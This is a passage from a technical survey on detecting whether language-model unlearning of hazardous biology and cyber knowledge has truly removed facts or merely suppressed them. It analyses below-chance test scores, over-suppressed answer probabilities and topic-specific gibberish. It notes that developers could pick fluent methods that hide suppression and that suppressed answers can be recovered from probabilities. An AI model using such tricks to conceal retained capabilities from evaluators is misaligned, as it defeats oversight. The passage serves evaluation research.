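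Shuffling the options solves this problem. If the evaluator places each right answer at random, independently for each question, a model that ignores the content of the options has exactly a one-in-four chance of being right, whichever letters it tends to choose, so the binomial test is valid. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used a more thorough version, giving a small Gemma model questions in all 24 orders of the four options. A model that always answers A is right in six of the 24. The repeats do not enlarge the sample, however, because a model that tends to choose one wrong statement may choose it in every order. With 868 questions, the evaluator should average over the orders and calculate the standard deviation for 868 answers rather than 20,832.

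Shuffling the options cannot correct for habits that depend on their content, such as choosing the longest one. The longest option is right for about 586 of the full 1,273 biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that were easy to guess. If the longest option were right for all 405, it would be right for only about 181 of the remaining 868, and a model that always chose it would score 21% on those without knowing any biology. This is the most extreme case, and the filtered models actually scored 34% to 35% on the 868 questions. But a habit like this could produce a below-chance score on any test if someone removed the easily guessed questions or the author wrote especially tempting wrong options.

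### Malformed answers scored as wrong

Unlike a person taking a forced-choice test, a language model cannot be made to answer with one of the letters. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gave the WMDP biology questions to a version of Zephyr modified with the unlearning method RMU. They counted an answer as valid if the model's next token was exactly A, B, C or D. Only 36.9% of the answers were valid, and 38.7% of those were right. The model's overall score therefore depends heavily on how the invalid answers are scored.

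| Treatment of the malformed answers | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 14.3% |
| Credit each with 25%, as for a random guess | 30.1% |
| Take whichever of the four letters the model scores highest | 30.2% |

Jang and colleagues used the 25% credit in their main results and reported the 14.3% in an appendix. On 1,273 questions, 14.3% means 182 right answers where guessing would give 318, a difference of almost nine standard deviations. But on the questions where the model's top choice was not a letter, the highest-scoring letter was right 25.2% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The letter scores therefore do not show avoidance, though an evaluator who saw only the 14.3% might take it as proof.

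The 38.7% on valid answers also does not require any retained knowledge. Jang and colleagues treat it as support for the view that unlearning suppresses knowledge without removing it, because it is well above chance (25%). But the never-learned models of O'Brien and colleagues scored 40% to 41% on the same set of biology questions. The comparison is imperfect, since the questions that drew a valid answer may be easier than average.

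Malformed answers also explain the very low scores in an earlier evaluation. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied RMU and a method based on gradient ascent to two models and tested them on three sets of questions. The twelve scores ran from 1.0% to 18.5%, but on the questions they did answer, the models were right between 29.6% and 68.9% of the time. The lowest score came from a Llama 3 model that answered only about 2% of the cybersecurity questions and got about half of those right. Doshi and Stickland also searched through training settings and intermediate versions until they found one that scored below 20%. A model can hardly score that low unless it stops answering or avoids the right answers, so the low scores partly reflect how they chose the models.

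Offering an option for not knowing has a similar effect. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. An NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time and an RMU model 62.5%, compared with 12.4% for the original model. The NPO model therefore could not have scored more than about 6%, however much knowledge it retained.

An evaluator should therefore report the share of malformed answers separately and calculate accuracy only on the valid ones. If token probabilities are available, taking the highest-scoring letter for every question is better because it leaves no answers out. The evaluator should choose the scoring rule before looking at the results. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that, after the same kind of retraining, unlearned models recovered their original accuracy when scored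 by the probability of the answer's letter, but not when scored by the probability of its text.

### Comparing with a measured score

Researchers often assume that a model without the relevant knowledge would score 25%. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states this assumption and treats accuracy near 25% as successful unlearning. Two later papers question it for WMDP. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 of them tested harmless knowledge. A model that kept its original accuracy of 58% on those 20 and guessed on the rest would score about 30%. *SHRED* (2026) searched the texts in the WMDP forget set for longer words from the correct answers. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of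 the matches were coincidences. Unlearning those texts would therefore leave much of the tested cybersecurity knowledge intact.

For biology, the filtered models provide a measured score for models that lack the knowledge, and it suggests that the standard test against chance is weak. A model that would score 35% on the 868 questions without knowing the facts has to avoid the right answer on about 36% of them before its expected score drops to 22.5%. If an evaluator instead compares it with a reference model that scored 35%, a score below about 31% is significant, allowing for sampling error in both scores. The evaluator would then detect avoidance half the time even if the model avoided the right answer on only 11% of the questions.

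This comparison is more sensitive, but the original argument doesn't apply to it. On shuffled questions, a model can score reliably below 25% only if it responds in some way to the content of the options. To score between 25% and 35%, it only has to guess worse than the reference model, and unlearning can cause this by damaging its ability to make sense of the options. Ten of the unlearned models that Jang and colleagues tested scored between 27.1% and 34.5% on the full set of biology questions when scored by letter, compared with about 40% for the never-learned models. These scores are all above chance, and damage explains them at least as well as hidden knowledge does.

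### Unlearned models that score below 25%

Scores below chance may go unnoticed because unlearning researchers usually treat lower accuracy as better. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), for instance, takes a lower WMDP score as a sign of stronger unlearning.

Training on wrong answers is the treatment most likely to teach avoidance. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned every wrong option of each question into a plain statement and trained Llama 3 on all of them. A model that fully learned these statements would give the right option the lowest probability of the four and score close to zero. But the training lowered accuracy less than RMU did, at settings that kept the loss of accuracy on other material to 5% or less. Retraining on separate facts then restored at least 88% of the original accuracy, so the model still held most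 of the knowledge.

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best candidate for a score truly below chance. Lang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write about 34,000 four-option questions on cyberattacks and tested eight unlearning methods on two models. One version of Llama 3, trained with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, fell from 62.0% to 16.8%, about eight points below chance. Its MMLU score fell only from 62.2% to 59.8%, so it could still answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Malformed answers can't be the cause, because Lang and colleagues took the highest-scoring of the four options as the answer, and the test is far too long for bad luck to explain the gap.

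If this model avoided the right answer to some questions and guessed on the rest, it avoided about 33% of the right answers. By the same reasoning, the original model's score of 62.0% means that it had learned about 49% of them. The unlearned model would then have been avoiding two-thirds of the answers the original had learned, and almost never giving the others except by guessing. This is possible because gradient ascent can push a right answer's probability below what a model that never learned it would assign.

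However, other scores in the same table are too low for avoidance to explain. An NPO version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral scored 9.75%. The original Mistral scored 58.9%, so it knew about 45% of the answers. A model that avoided all the answers it knew and guessed on the other questions would still score 13.7%. The NPO version had also collapsed. It received the lowest possible fluency rating and scored 25.51% on MMLU, the same as a model that always answers C. A gradient-ascent version of Mistral scored 12.26% on the cyberattack questions, and its MMLU score of 24.65% is the same as that of a model that always answers B.

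If these two models also kept choosing one letter in the cyberattack questions, the correct answers must be spread very unevenly across the letters. The Llama 3 model could then have scored 16.8% by favouring a letter that was rarely correct. Lang and colleagues do not report which letters their models chose. Counting those letters, or repeating the test with the options shuffled, would show whether this model was avoiding the correct answers.

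## Unusually low probability for the correct answer

A multiple-choice score shows which option a model ranked first, but not how much less probable the correct one was. An evaluator who can read token probabilities can check for *over-suppression*, where the correct answer is less probable than it would be in a model that never learned the fact. Common unlearning methods tend to cause over-suppression, and Kaleem found it in every unlearned model he compared with one that was never taught the facts. It is good evidence that someone has trained the model against a certain kind of answer, but weaker evidence that the model still knows the particular fact. To establish that, the evaluator also needs the probabilities of wrong answers.

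### Why unlearning goes past ignorance

Suppose a model assigns a log-probability near 0 to a fact it has learned, and a model never taught that fact would assign it −9. An ideal unlearning method would lower the value to −9 and stop. Neither gradient ascent nor NPO stops there, although NPO gives its updates less weight as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, the value Kaleem used, an NPO update at −9 still has 58% of its starting weight. The weight doesn't fall to 5% until the log-probability reaches about −37.

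For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate, while under NPO the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is slower but still without limit. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1% of TOFU, the model came closest to the retrained one at the sixth step and then moved away. The best step at which to stop varied between tasks, and they found no pattern.

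*H2DF* (Yao, 2026) proposes a point at which to stop raising the loss on forgotten text. It measures the loss on comparable text outside the training data and sets a target band for each forgotten text from the median to the 90th percentile of those losses, so about 10% of the comparison text lies above the band. In a test on news articles, a version that only pushed losses up to the band left 47.0% of the forgotten texts above it after 40 steps and 79.5% after 50. Adding a penalty for going too high reduced these shares to 30.0% and 56.0%. However, the loss on text the model was supposed to keep rose about as much as the loss on the forgotten text, so much of the overshoot was general damage to the model. An evaluator has to subtract that damage before calling an answer suppressed.

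### Models with hidden facts and models without them

Kaleem used invented people to compare hidden facts with absent ones. Each of the twelve birth cities was a single token, so he could read its probability directly. He taught GPT-2 Small and the Qwen3 model the cities of 108 people, in six wordings each, until they named almost all of them correctly. He then tried to make the models forget 48 of those people but remember the other 60. Another 48 people were the controls. The reference models had the same training without the 48 people to be forgotten.

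To make models that certainly still held the facts, he applied NPO but froze the lower layers. He froze the first 11 of GPT-2's 12 layers in one version and the first 9 in another. For Qwen3, he froze the first 27 of 28 layers in two versions and the first 21 in a third. The frozen layers process every prompt exactly as they did before unlearning, so anything they encoded about a person's city is still there. Only the upper layers could learn to keep it out of the answer. He also ran NPO, RMU and gradient ascent with a retain loss on models without frozen layers.

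Unlearning that goes further also does more harm, so he compared the models at a similar point. He kept the first version that met three conditions:

- It named the right city for at most 15% of the people to be forgotten.
- It kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the people to be retained.
- Its perplexity on ordinary sentences had risen by no more than 20%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this allows a rise of about 0.18 nats.

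Gradient ascent never met all three conditions, and RMU met them only on Qwen3. For NPO on Qwen3, he relaxed the perplexity limit to 35% after no run qualified in the first round. That left eleven models: five with frozen layers, five from ordinary NPO and one from RMU.

He compared each with a reference model using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *UNO* (2025) explains the AUROC as the probability that a person drawn at random from the unlearned model's results has a higher score than one drawn at random from the reference model's, with ties counting half. At 0.5, the two models are indistinguishable. Near 0, the unlearned model almost always scores lower.

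In the models with frozen layers, accuracy separated hidden facts from absent ones little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.55 on the wordings used in training and 0.51 to 0.58 on new ones. This is partly because the models were selected for low accuracy.

The log-probability of the correct city gave AUROCs of 0.10 to 0.17 for all eleven unlearned models. This means that in at least 83% of the pairs, the unlearned model gave the correct answer a lower probability than the reference model. When never-taught models were compared with each other, the AUROC was never below 0.37. For GPT-2, the average log-probability was −9.0 in the reference model, −33 and −36 after ordinary NPO, and −28 and −46 in the versions with frozen layers. A log-probability of −46 is a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰. For Qwen3, the average fell from −11.4 to about −70 in the versions with frozen layers.

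### Subtracting the fall on control facts

Some of this drop also occurred for people no model had ever learned about. The table's last column gives the additional drop for the forgotten people, which is the part specific to them. All figures are in nats below the reference model.

| Model and treatment | Versions | Forgotten people | Control people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, frozen lower layers | 2 | 18.6 to 36.8 | 10.0 to 14.1 | 8.6 to 22.7 |
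| GPT-2, NPO | 2 | 23.7 to 26.5 | 15.9 to 16.8 | 7.8 to 9.7 |
| Qwen3, frozen lower layers | 3 | 57.7 to 60.8 | 13.4 to 21.4 | 38.8 to 44.3 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 3 | 23.2 to 46.1 | 10.0 to 14.6 | 13.2 to 31.5 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

The difference was statistically distinguishable from zero in all eleven models. Even the smallest, 6.7 nats for RMU, divides the probability by about 800.

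Kaleem describes the fall on the control people as damage, but unlearning more likely taught the models to avoid naming a city when the question is about someone they do not recognise. General damage to the models' language would not explain the fall, because their average loss on ordinary sentences rose by at most 0.3 nats per token, while the log-probability of the control people's cities fell by 10 nats or more in every model except the RMU one. The models also still answered correctly for most of the people they were supposed to remember. If they did learn this avoidance, an evaluator with a reference model for comparison can find a trace of unlearning even in questions about people who never existed.

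The size of the drop in the correct answer's probability is a poor measure of how much knowledge is left. Kaleem retrained the Qwen3 models on half of the people they had been made to forget and tested them on the other half. The RMU model, where the probability had fallen least, recovered most clearly, with an AUROC of 0.82 against the never-taught model. The probability had fallen three to six times as far in the NPO models, but their AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.61.

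### The right city or cities in general

A model that never learned a person's city has no reason to rank it below the others, as Kaleem argues. But he recorded only the probability of the correct city, so his results do not show how it ranked. The unlearned models may have made all twelve cities improbable and other words more probable.

Accuracy gives only a hint of whether the right city dropped below its rivals. The two GPT-2 versions with frozen layers still chose the right city for 14.6% of the forgotten people, and the RMU model for 14.9%. Guessing among twelve cities would give 8.3%, and a model that ranked the right city below a rival for everyone would score zero. But a model that ranked it first for 15% of people and last for everyone else would also score 15%. Some correct answers were bound to remain, because Kaleem stopped as soon as accuracy had fallen that far.

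Comparing the right city with the wrong ones would settle the question. For each person, the evaluator calculates

$$D=\log p(\text{correct city})-\frac{1}{11}\sum_{\text{wrong cities}}\log p(\text{wrong city})$$

A model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities by dividing by a total that is the same for all tokens. This total cancels out in *D*, so if training has only raised the score of an unrelated word, every city becomes less probable but *D* does not change. Suppose the correct city has a log-probability of −46. If the wrong cities also average −46, *D* is 0 and the model has stopped naming cities. If they average −20, *D* is −26 and training has specifically suppressed the correct city.

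Because Kaleem's people are invented, a model that never learned about them should have an average *D* of about 0, whichever cities it tends to favor. Ranks work too and are less sensitive to extreme values. With twelve cities, such a model would rank the correct one at 6.5 on average, where 1 is the most probable. Over 48 people the standard error is about 0.5, so an average rank above about 7.3 would be significant at the 5% level. With real facts, the evaluator still needs a reference model, because some answers are more popular than others. A model that never learned about a scientist may still assign Paris a higher probability than Oslo as the birthplace.

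Existing research gives reason to expect that the wrong answers become less likely too. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) repeats a small simulation in which training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely. Other answers also become less likely, and the probability moves to whichever answer was already most likely. So once unlearning has made the correct city less likely than it would be for an ignorant model, further steps may lower the probabilities of most of the cities together. The method in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) deliberately lowers the probabilities of the correct token and its strongest alternatives, keeping them about equally likely. A model treated this way could look over-suppressed when judged by the correct answer's log-probability, but ignorant when judged by *D*.

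TOFU's standard test of forgetting is also relative, since it compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models favour right answers over wrong ones. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, NPO with a retain loss passed this test even when they removed 10% of the authors. They reported each method at its best point in training, and finding no difference does not prove that there is none. Still, the result suggests that NPO can leave the balance between right and wrong answers looking fairly normal.

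If an entire class of answers has become improbable, the evaluator can tell that someone altered the model, but not whether it ever contained the facts. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, applied circuit breaking to models whose training data they had already filtered, and a developer could use NPO in the same way. A correct answer that is much less probable than the alternatives is stronger evidence of suppressed knowledge, because the model must contain some information about which answer is correct to consistently give it a low probability. Anyone who can read the probabilities might then recover the answer by picking the least likely candidate.

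This gives developers a reason to decide when to stop unlearning by comparing the forgotten token with its alternatives. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) aims only for the forgotten token to lose its clear lead over the strongest alternatives. A model whose training stopped there might show no over-suppression, so a normal log-probability for the correct answer is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

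### Knowledge that returns in new wordings

An answer can also become improbable in one wording while the model still gives it in another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used NPO to try to make a model forget that a fictitious author writes in English. The original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 on TOFU's probability measure, but the model still replied that she mainly writes in English. They found that lowering the probability of the targeted sentence tends to raise the probability of other likely sentences, which often mean the same thing. Kaleem's one-token answers avoid much of this problem, but most real facts can be worded in several ways.

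Yang and Yeung measured how much knowledge survives unlearning when it is tested in new wordings. In each of 45 runs (nine models with five random seeds each), they taught a model four invented facts to remove later and four to keep. They then trained a reference model in the same way, but without the four facts to be removed. From the taught models, they made 820 unlearned versions using gradient ascent, NPO and three methods meant to restore the model's earlier behaviour.

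Researchers often judge unlearning by how closely a model's output probabilities match those of a retrained model on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung took unlearned models that did well by this standard and asked about the facts they were meant to forget in new wordings. The average loss was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16). Loss is the negative of log-probability, so the answers were about 17 times more probable than at the never-learned level, which means the models still knew the facts.

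Kaleem cites this figure as an example of the effect he found, but it shows the opposite. In his experiment, the answer's log-probability was lower than the reference model's, so the answer was too improbable. Yang and Yeung found a loss lower than the reference model's, which means the answer was too probable, and their description of the gap as residual knowledge confirms this. The results are easy to confuse because each paper describes its own as below the level of a model that never learned the facts.

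Another result in the same paper does support Kaleem. Yang and Yeung found that gradient ascent and NPO could raise the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference model's. The output probabilities of models trained with these methods also diverged more from the reference model's, by about 5 to 7 on the paper's scale, compared with 2 to 4 for the better restoration methods. Trying 32 combinations of settings did not eliminate the difference.

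The same methods can therefore suppress knowledge too much or too little. Of the versions that Yang and Yeung made with gradient ascent, NPO and one of the restoration methods, between 77% and 87% still showed too much knowledge when tested in new wordings. They attribute this to training that suppresses only the wordings it includes. The versions also differed in how strongly training protected the retained facts, which may explain why some suppressed too much and others too little. An outsider doesn't know which wordings the developer used, and should score several wordings separately. Averaging the scores could make an answer look normal when it is too improbable in one wording and too probable in another.

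### A screening test with control facts

Yang and Yeung's screening test looks for residual knowledge, and it does not need a retrained reference model. For every target fact and every control fact, the evaluator calculates how far the loss has moved from the base model's:

$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{model under test}}(\text{fact})-\ell_{\text{base}}(\text{fact})$$

Subtracting the base model's loss corrects for some sentences being harder to predict than others, and scoring both groups with the same model corrects for general damage to that model. The evaluator then uses a rank test to check whether the target facts have unusually low values of Δ. With four targets and sixteen controls, the clearest possible result is that the four targets have the four lowest values, which happened in 238 of the 820 unlearned versions.

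The test could not flag any of the 820 versions with only four controls, but it flagged 498 with sixteen. The design needed at least eight.

The test flagged all 45 models that still openly knew the facts and wrongly flagged only one of the 45 reference models. Passing is much weaker evidence than being flagged. Of the 322 unlearned versions that passed, only 28% differed from the never-learned level by no more than retrainings normally differ from one another. Some altered models also pass even though they still have the knowledge.

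One reason is that the test is one-sided. A model that gives the correct answer far too little probability has a high loss on the target facts, so it passes easily. To detect over-suppression, an evaluator can use the same ranking to check whether the losses on the target facts are too high. With four target facts, testing a single model in both directions at an overall level of 5% requires at least four controls. The chance of the most extreme ordering is then 1 in 70 on each side. With three controls it would be 1 in 35, which is above the 2.5% allowed on each side. More controls would help detect smaller effects. Even a clear result has the same ambiguity as Kaleem's, and the evaluator would still have to compare right answers with wrong ones.

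### False alarms and access to probabilities

Kaleem's eleven detections out of eleven provide little evidence about how often a never-taught model would show the same sign. He compared only two further reference models of each type with the first. None of these four comparisons gave a false alarm, but a true false-alarm rate of 50% would produce that result about 6% of the time. The size of the effect is more reassuring, since even the smallest drop, 7.8 nats, was well outside the usual variation between retrainings.

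Neither study included models with other kinds of training that can lower an answer's probability. If a chatbot begins its reply with a refusal, almost all the probability goes to the refusal's opening words, leaving very little for a city. Comparing the right answer with wrong ones should remove much of this effect, because a refusal lowers the probability of all of them. Training a model to prefer some replies over others can also make the rejected replies less probable, whatever facts they contain.

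Measurement errors can also look like suppression. In an early version of his analysis, Kaleem added blank tokens in front of shorter prompts to run several at once, which shifted the positions at which GPT-2 read the prompts. One correct answer's log-probability fell from −0.0012, with the prompt run alone, to −3.94. After he fixed the error, the taught model's accuracy on the people to be forgotten rose from 38% to 100%. An evaluator can catch such mistakes by first scoring some facts that the model clearly knows.

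The evidence comes from small models and invented facts. Yang and Yeung's 45 runs used models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Kaleem used even smaller models. Real facts usually take more than one token to express and are linked to many other facts, so suppression may spread differently.

Access is a bigger obstacle for an outsider. Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, and a list of the few most likely tokens would not help because it would usually omit an answer at −9 as well as one at −46. Sampling replies is possible but expensive. If ignorance corresponds to −9, the evaluator would need about 24,000 replies, none containing the correct answer, to show at the 5% level that the answer's probability is lower than that.

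## Incoherent answers on one topic

Chen and colleagues asked Yi-34B about an attack with plague bacteria before and after applying RMU to it. The original model gave a readable answer. The RMU version wrote "The on; Hypothetical, on answer / What does it does" and ended by repeating the word "Answer". When asked which of several methods were spatial clustering algorithms, the RMU version explained each one in a sentence and chose the same option as the original.

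Broken language on one topic and normal language elsewhere is fairly good evidence that someone altered the model. An evaluator can look for this pattern in any language model, since the check requires only the model's answers. The pattern is weaker evidence of suppressed knowledge, because the unlearning method RMU scrambles a model's hidden states on biology text whether or not the model had learned the biology.

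### Why a random hidden state produces broken text

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what the later layers do once RMU has moved the hidden state close to its fixed random vector *c***u**. They write the hidden state as *c***u** + ε, where ε is a small leftover error that varies from token to token. The later layers *g* and a final matrix *W* turn this state into a score for every possible next token. Because ε is small, the scores are approximately

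$$W\,g(c\mathbf{u})+W\,J\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g* at *c***u**. The first term is the same for every prompt. Anything the model could still use from the question has to come through the second term, which Dang and colleagues treat as random noise.

If ε were exactly zero, the later layers would receive the same vector at every position in the text. Attention, which combines information from different positions, would average identical vectors, so the model would make the same prediction at every position. A model that always chose the most probable word would then repeat a single word, much as Yi-34B did with "Answer", while one that sampled words in proportion to their probability would write a string of unrelated words. In practice ε is not zero, which probably explains why "Hypothetical", a word from the question, appeared in the reply.

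*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proves that when RMU's forget loss is small, a standard measure of the statistical dependence between the hidden state and the next token must also be small.

Measurements fit this account. Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest raw score at each of the first 30 tokens of its answers. The scores were generally lower after RMU, so the model favoured its top choice less strongly. Chen and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. On WMDP questions, RMU raised Yi-34B's entropy from 1.84 to 4.21. If they used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from 6 equally likely next tokens to 67. On MMLU questions, entropy rose only from 1.89 to 2.07, because RMU's retain loss keeps the hidden states close to their original values on other text.

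### Why NPO damages other subjects

NPO's forget loss makes chosen text less probable but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Lowering those probabilities also changes weights the model uses for every subject, and only the retain loss limits the damage. In Chen and colleagues' published examples, the NPO version of Yi-34B answered both a virology question and an unrelated public-health question with only reserved marker tokens, which have no meaning in ordinary text. The NPO version of Zephyr answered an economics question with "Solution: The, and, in a,".

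Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that NPO damaged Yi-34B's unrelated answers much more than the occasional minor formatting artifacts they describe. The model's MMLU accuracy fell from 72.4% to 41.5% after NPO, but only to 70.6% after RMU. They also measured how many words the answers to 3,000 MMLU prompts shared with the original model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.25 after RMU and 0.016 after NPO.

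The two methods have opposite effects on a model's confidence. On WMDP questions, NPO lowered Zephyr's entropy from 1.96 to 0.001, so nearly all the probability fell on a single next token, while RMU raised it to 3.88. An evaluator who can read token probabilities may be able to tell which kind of method produced the nonsense.

How much gibberish a model produces depends heavily on the unlearning method and its settings. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made two models of about 3 billion parameters unlearn four topics one after another, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. After NPO, 25.3% of Llama 3.2's answers and 12.8% of Ministral 3's answers on these topics were gibberish. After gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, the figures were 84.1% and 94.1%. In examples from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* by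 Li and colleagues, a model treated with gradient ascent alone repeats "always" in reply to everything, including general-knowledge questions.

A model that writes nonsense on every subject could be broken, so an evaluator learns little from its nonsense on the target topic. Incoherent answers are therefore most useful for detecting RMU and similar methods that don't affect answers on other subjects.

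### Methods that keep the text fluent

Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model stayed fluent because its replacement answers were ordinary prose. Later methods have made fluency an explicit goal. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) added a loss term that rewards fluent text about the erased subject. Without this term, the model wrote gibberish when asked about that subject, though two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, stayed fluent without it. Peleg and colleagues trained models to say that they could not verify the information, a reply they took from the original model's answers to questions about nonexistent things. Their two 3-billion-parameter models gave no gibberish answers. *TULIP* (2026) reports an unlearning method that leaves models often giving plausible but wrong answers.

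Coherent answers would be evidence against suppression only if most suppressed models wrote nonsense, and whether they do depends on the method the developer chose. A developer who reads a few sample answers before releasing a model would notice RMU's word strings and could easily switch to a more fluent method. Even a method that often produces nonsense can leave a fluent answer with the fact still in it. *TULIP* found that NPO sometimes changed only the format of an answer, so the model began with a different word but could still go on to give the correct information.

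### A classifier that reads only the answers

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise an unlearned model from its text. They made an RMU version and an NPO version of each of four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. For each pairing of an original model with an unlearned version, they collected both models' answers to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions, then trained a text classifier to identify which of the two had written an answer. They tested it on answers to 355 new questions from each set and to 355 ordinary chat requests from the UltraChat collection. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

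| Model | RMU, WMDP | RMU, MMLU | RMU, UltraChat | NPO, lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 99.4% |
| Yi (34 billion) | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 98.9% |

A classifier that read internal activations was right at least 98% of the time in every test, but an outsider would not have these.

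The classifier's 95.8% accuracy on Yi-34B's MMLU answers must come from habits of wording or format that are subtler than nonsense. The RMU version of Yi-34B writes normally on other subjects, and a perplexity test could not tell its MMLU answers from the original model's. When Chen and colleagues trained the classifier only on WMDP answers, its accuracy on Yi-34B's MMLU answers fell to 61.4%, so training on broken text did little to help it detect those subtler habits.

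They conclude that larger models are easier to detect. However, they also used different RMU settings for different models. The weight on the retain loss was 350 for the two larger models, but 1,200 for Zephyr and 1,300 for Llama. The larger models may have changed more on other subjects because the training protected those subjects differently.

The study's main gap is that it compares each unlearned model only with its own original, which knew the facts. It includes no model trained without the hazardous text. Such a model would also answer WMDP questions differently from the original, probably more vaguely and with more mistakes, and the classifier might label its answers as unlearned. The accuracies above therefore do not show how often the classifier would mistake real ignorance for unlearning, and an evaluator needs that false-alarm rate to calculate a likelihood ratio.

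### How ignorance reads

A language model that lacks a single fact usually makes up a fluent answer. Peleg and colleagues' results support this, although they did not set out to test it. Before any unlearning, Ministral 3 failed to give 40% of the facts they asked about, however they worded the direct and indirect questions, but only 0.2% of its answers were gibberish. Llama 3.2 failed on 26% of the facts and gave 0.4% gibberish. Even if every gibberish answer had been about a fact the model couldn't give, gibberish would make up no more than 2% or 3% of the answers about those facts.

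These models still knew a good deal about the subjects in question. A model that has never read about an entire field may do worse. Rathi and Radford's phrase-filtered medical models were often incoherent on health questions but not on other subjects. RMU produces the same pattern, but Rathi and Radford had not suppressed any knowledge.

The kind of incoherence may still help distinguish suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. The medical models' poor answers were mostly real sentences, while models altered with RMU often produce no sentences. Ungrammatical answers on only one subject are therefore stronger evidence of tampering than rambling answers. This conclusion rests on a handful of printed examples, and the medical models were small.

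Researchers could measure the false-alarm rate with existing models. O'Brien and colleagues released their unfiltered and filtered models, and versions of both with circuit breaking. Researchers could apply RMU and NPO to the unfiltered model, ask all the versions the same biology questions, and count the incoherent answers. Applying RMU and NPO to the filtered model as well would show whether the incoherence depends on the model having knowledge to suppress. These models have no chat training, so the results might not apply to commercial chatbots.

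### Running the test

An evaluator needs two sets of questions that differ in subject but match in length, format and difficulty. Chen and colleagues included the answer options and asked for an analysis in their MMLU prompts, but gave only the question in their WMDP prompts. This mismatch matters little when an evaluator compares a model with its original version, since both get the same prompts. But an evaluator without the original has to compare one subject with another, and could mistake a difference in format for a difference in knowledge. For hazardous virology, good comparison questions might come from plant biology or geology, which have equally rare vocabulary.

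Chen and colleagues measured the fluency of answers by calculating their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is higher when GPT-2 predicts the text less well. RMU clearly shifted the perplexities of Yi-34B's answers to 3,000 WMDP questions, but on 3,000 MMLU questions the distributions before and after RMU were indistinguishable.

Technical terms also raise perplexity, so an evaluator should give the same questions to a few other models of similar size and calculate

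$$\delta=\bigl(\log\text{PPL}_{\text{on topic}}-\log\text{PPL}_{\text{off topic}}\bigr)_{\text{tested}}-\bigl(\log\text{PPL}_{\text{on topic}}-\log\text{PPL}_{\text{off topic}}\bigr)_{\text{others}}$$

A value near zero means that changing the subject affects the tested model's fluency no more than that of the other models. The best comparison would be a model that never learned the subject.

Perplexity often misses endless repetition, a common kind of nonsense. Once a word has appeared ten times in a row, GPT-2 assigns a high probability to an eleventh, so a loop can score as very fluent text. Very short or empty answers are also a problem. An evaluator should therefore also count repeated phrases and blank replies, and read a sample of the answers.

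A grading model can catch loops, but its scores depend on its instructions. The scale in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reserves full marks for coherence for answers with no hallucinations, yet it also tells the grader that a wrong answer can score 100. A grader that followed the first instruction would mark down fluent but false answers from a model that lacks the knowledge. The instructions in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) suit this test better because they allow false claims to count as coherent and don't treat a refusal as automatically incoherent. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses a ready-made classifier that sorts answers into noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean text.

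The evaluator should ask each question several times and record the share of incoherent answers. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, but they counted the classifier as correct if it was right about any one of them. Random guessing would pass that test 97% of the time. The classifier's score for the RMU version of Llama 3.1 on MMLU questions rose only from 78.9% to 84.6%, so it tended to make the same mistake on all five answers to a question, which makes repeated answers a poor substitute for more questions.

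An evaluator who asks 30 questions on the topic and 30 off it would need at least five incoherent answers on the topic, even with none off it, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (one-sided p = 0.026). Peleg and colleagues found a rate of 12.8% for NPO on Ministral 3. At that rate, the evaluator would expect about four incoherent answers on the topic, so 30 questions would often be too few.

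### Harmless causes

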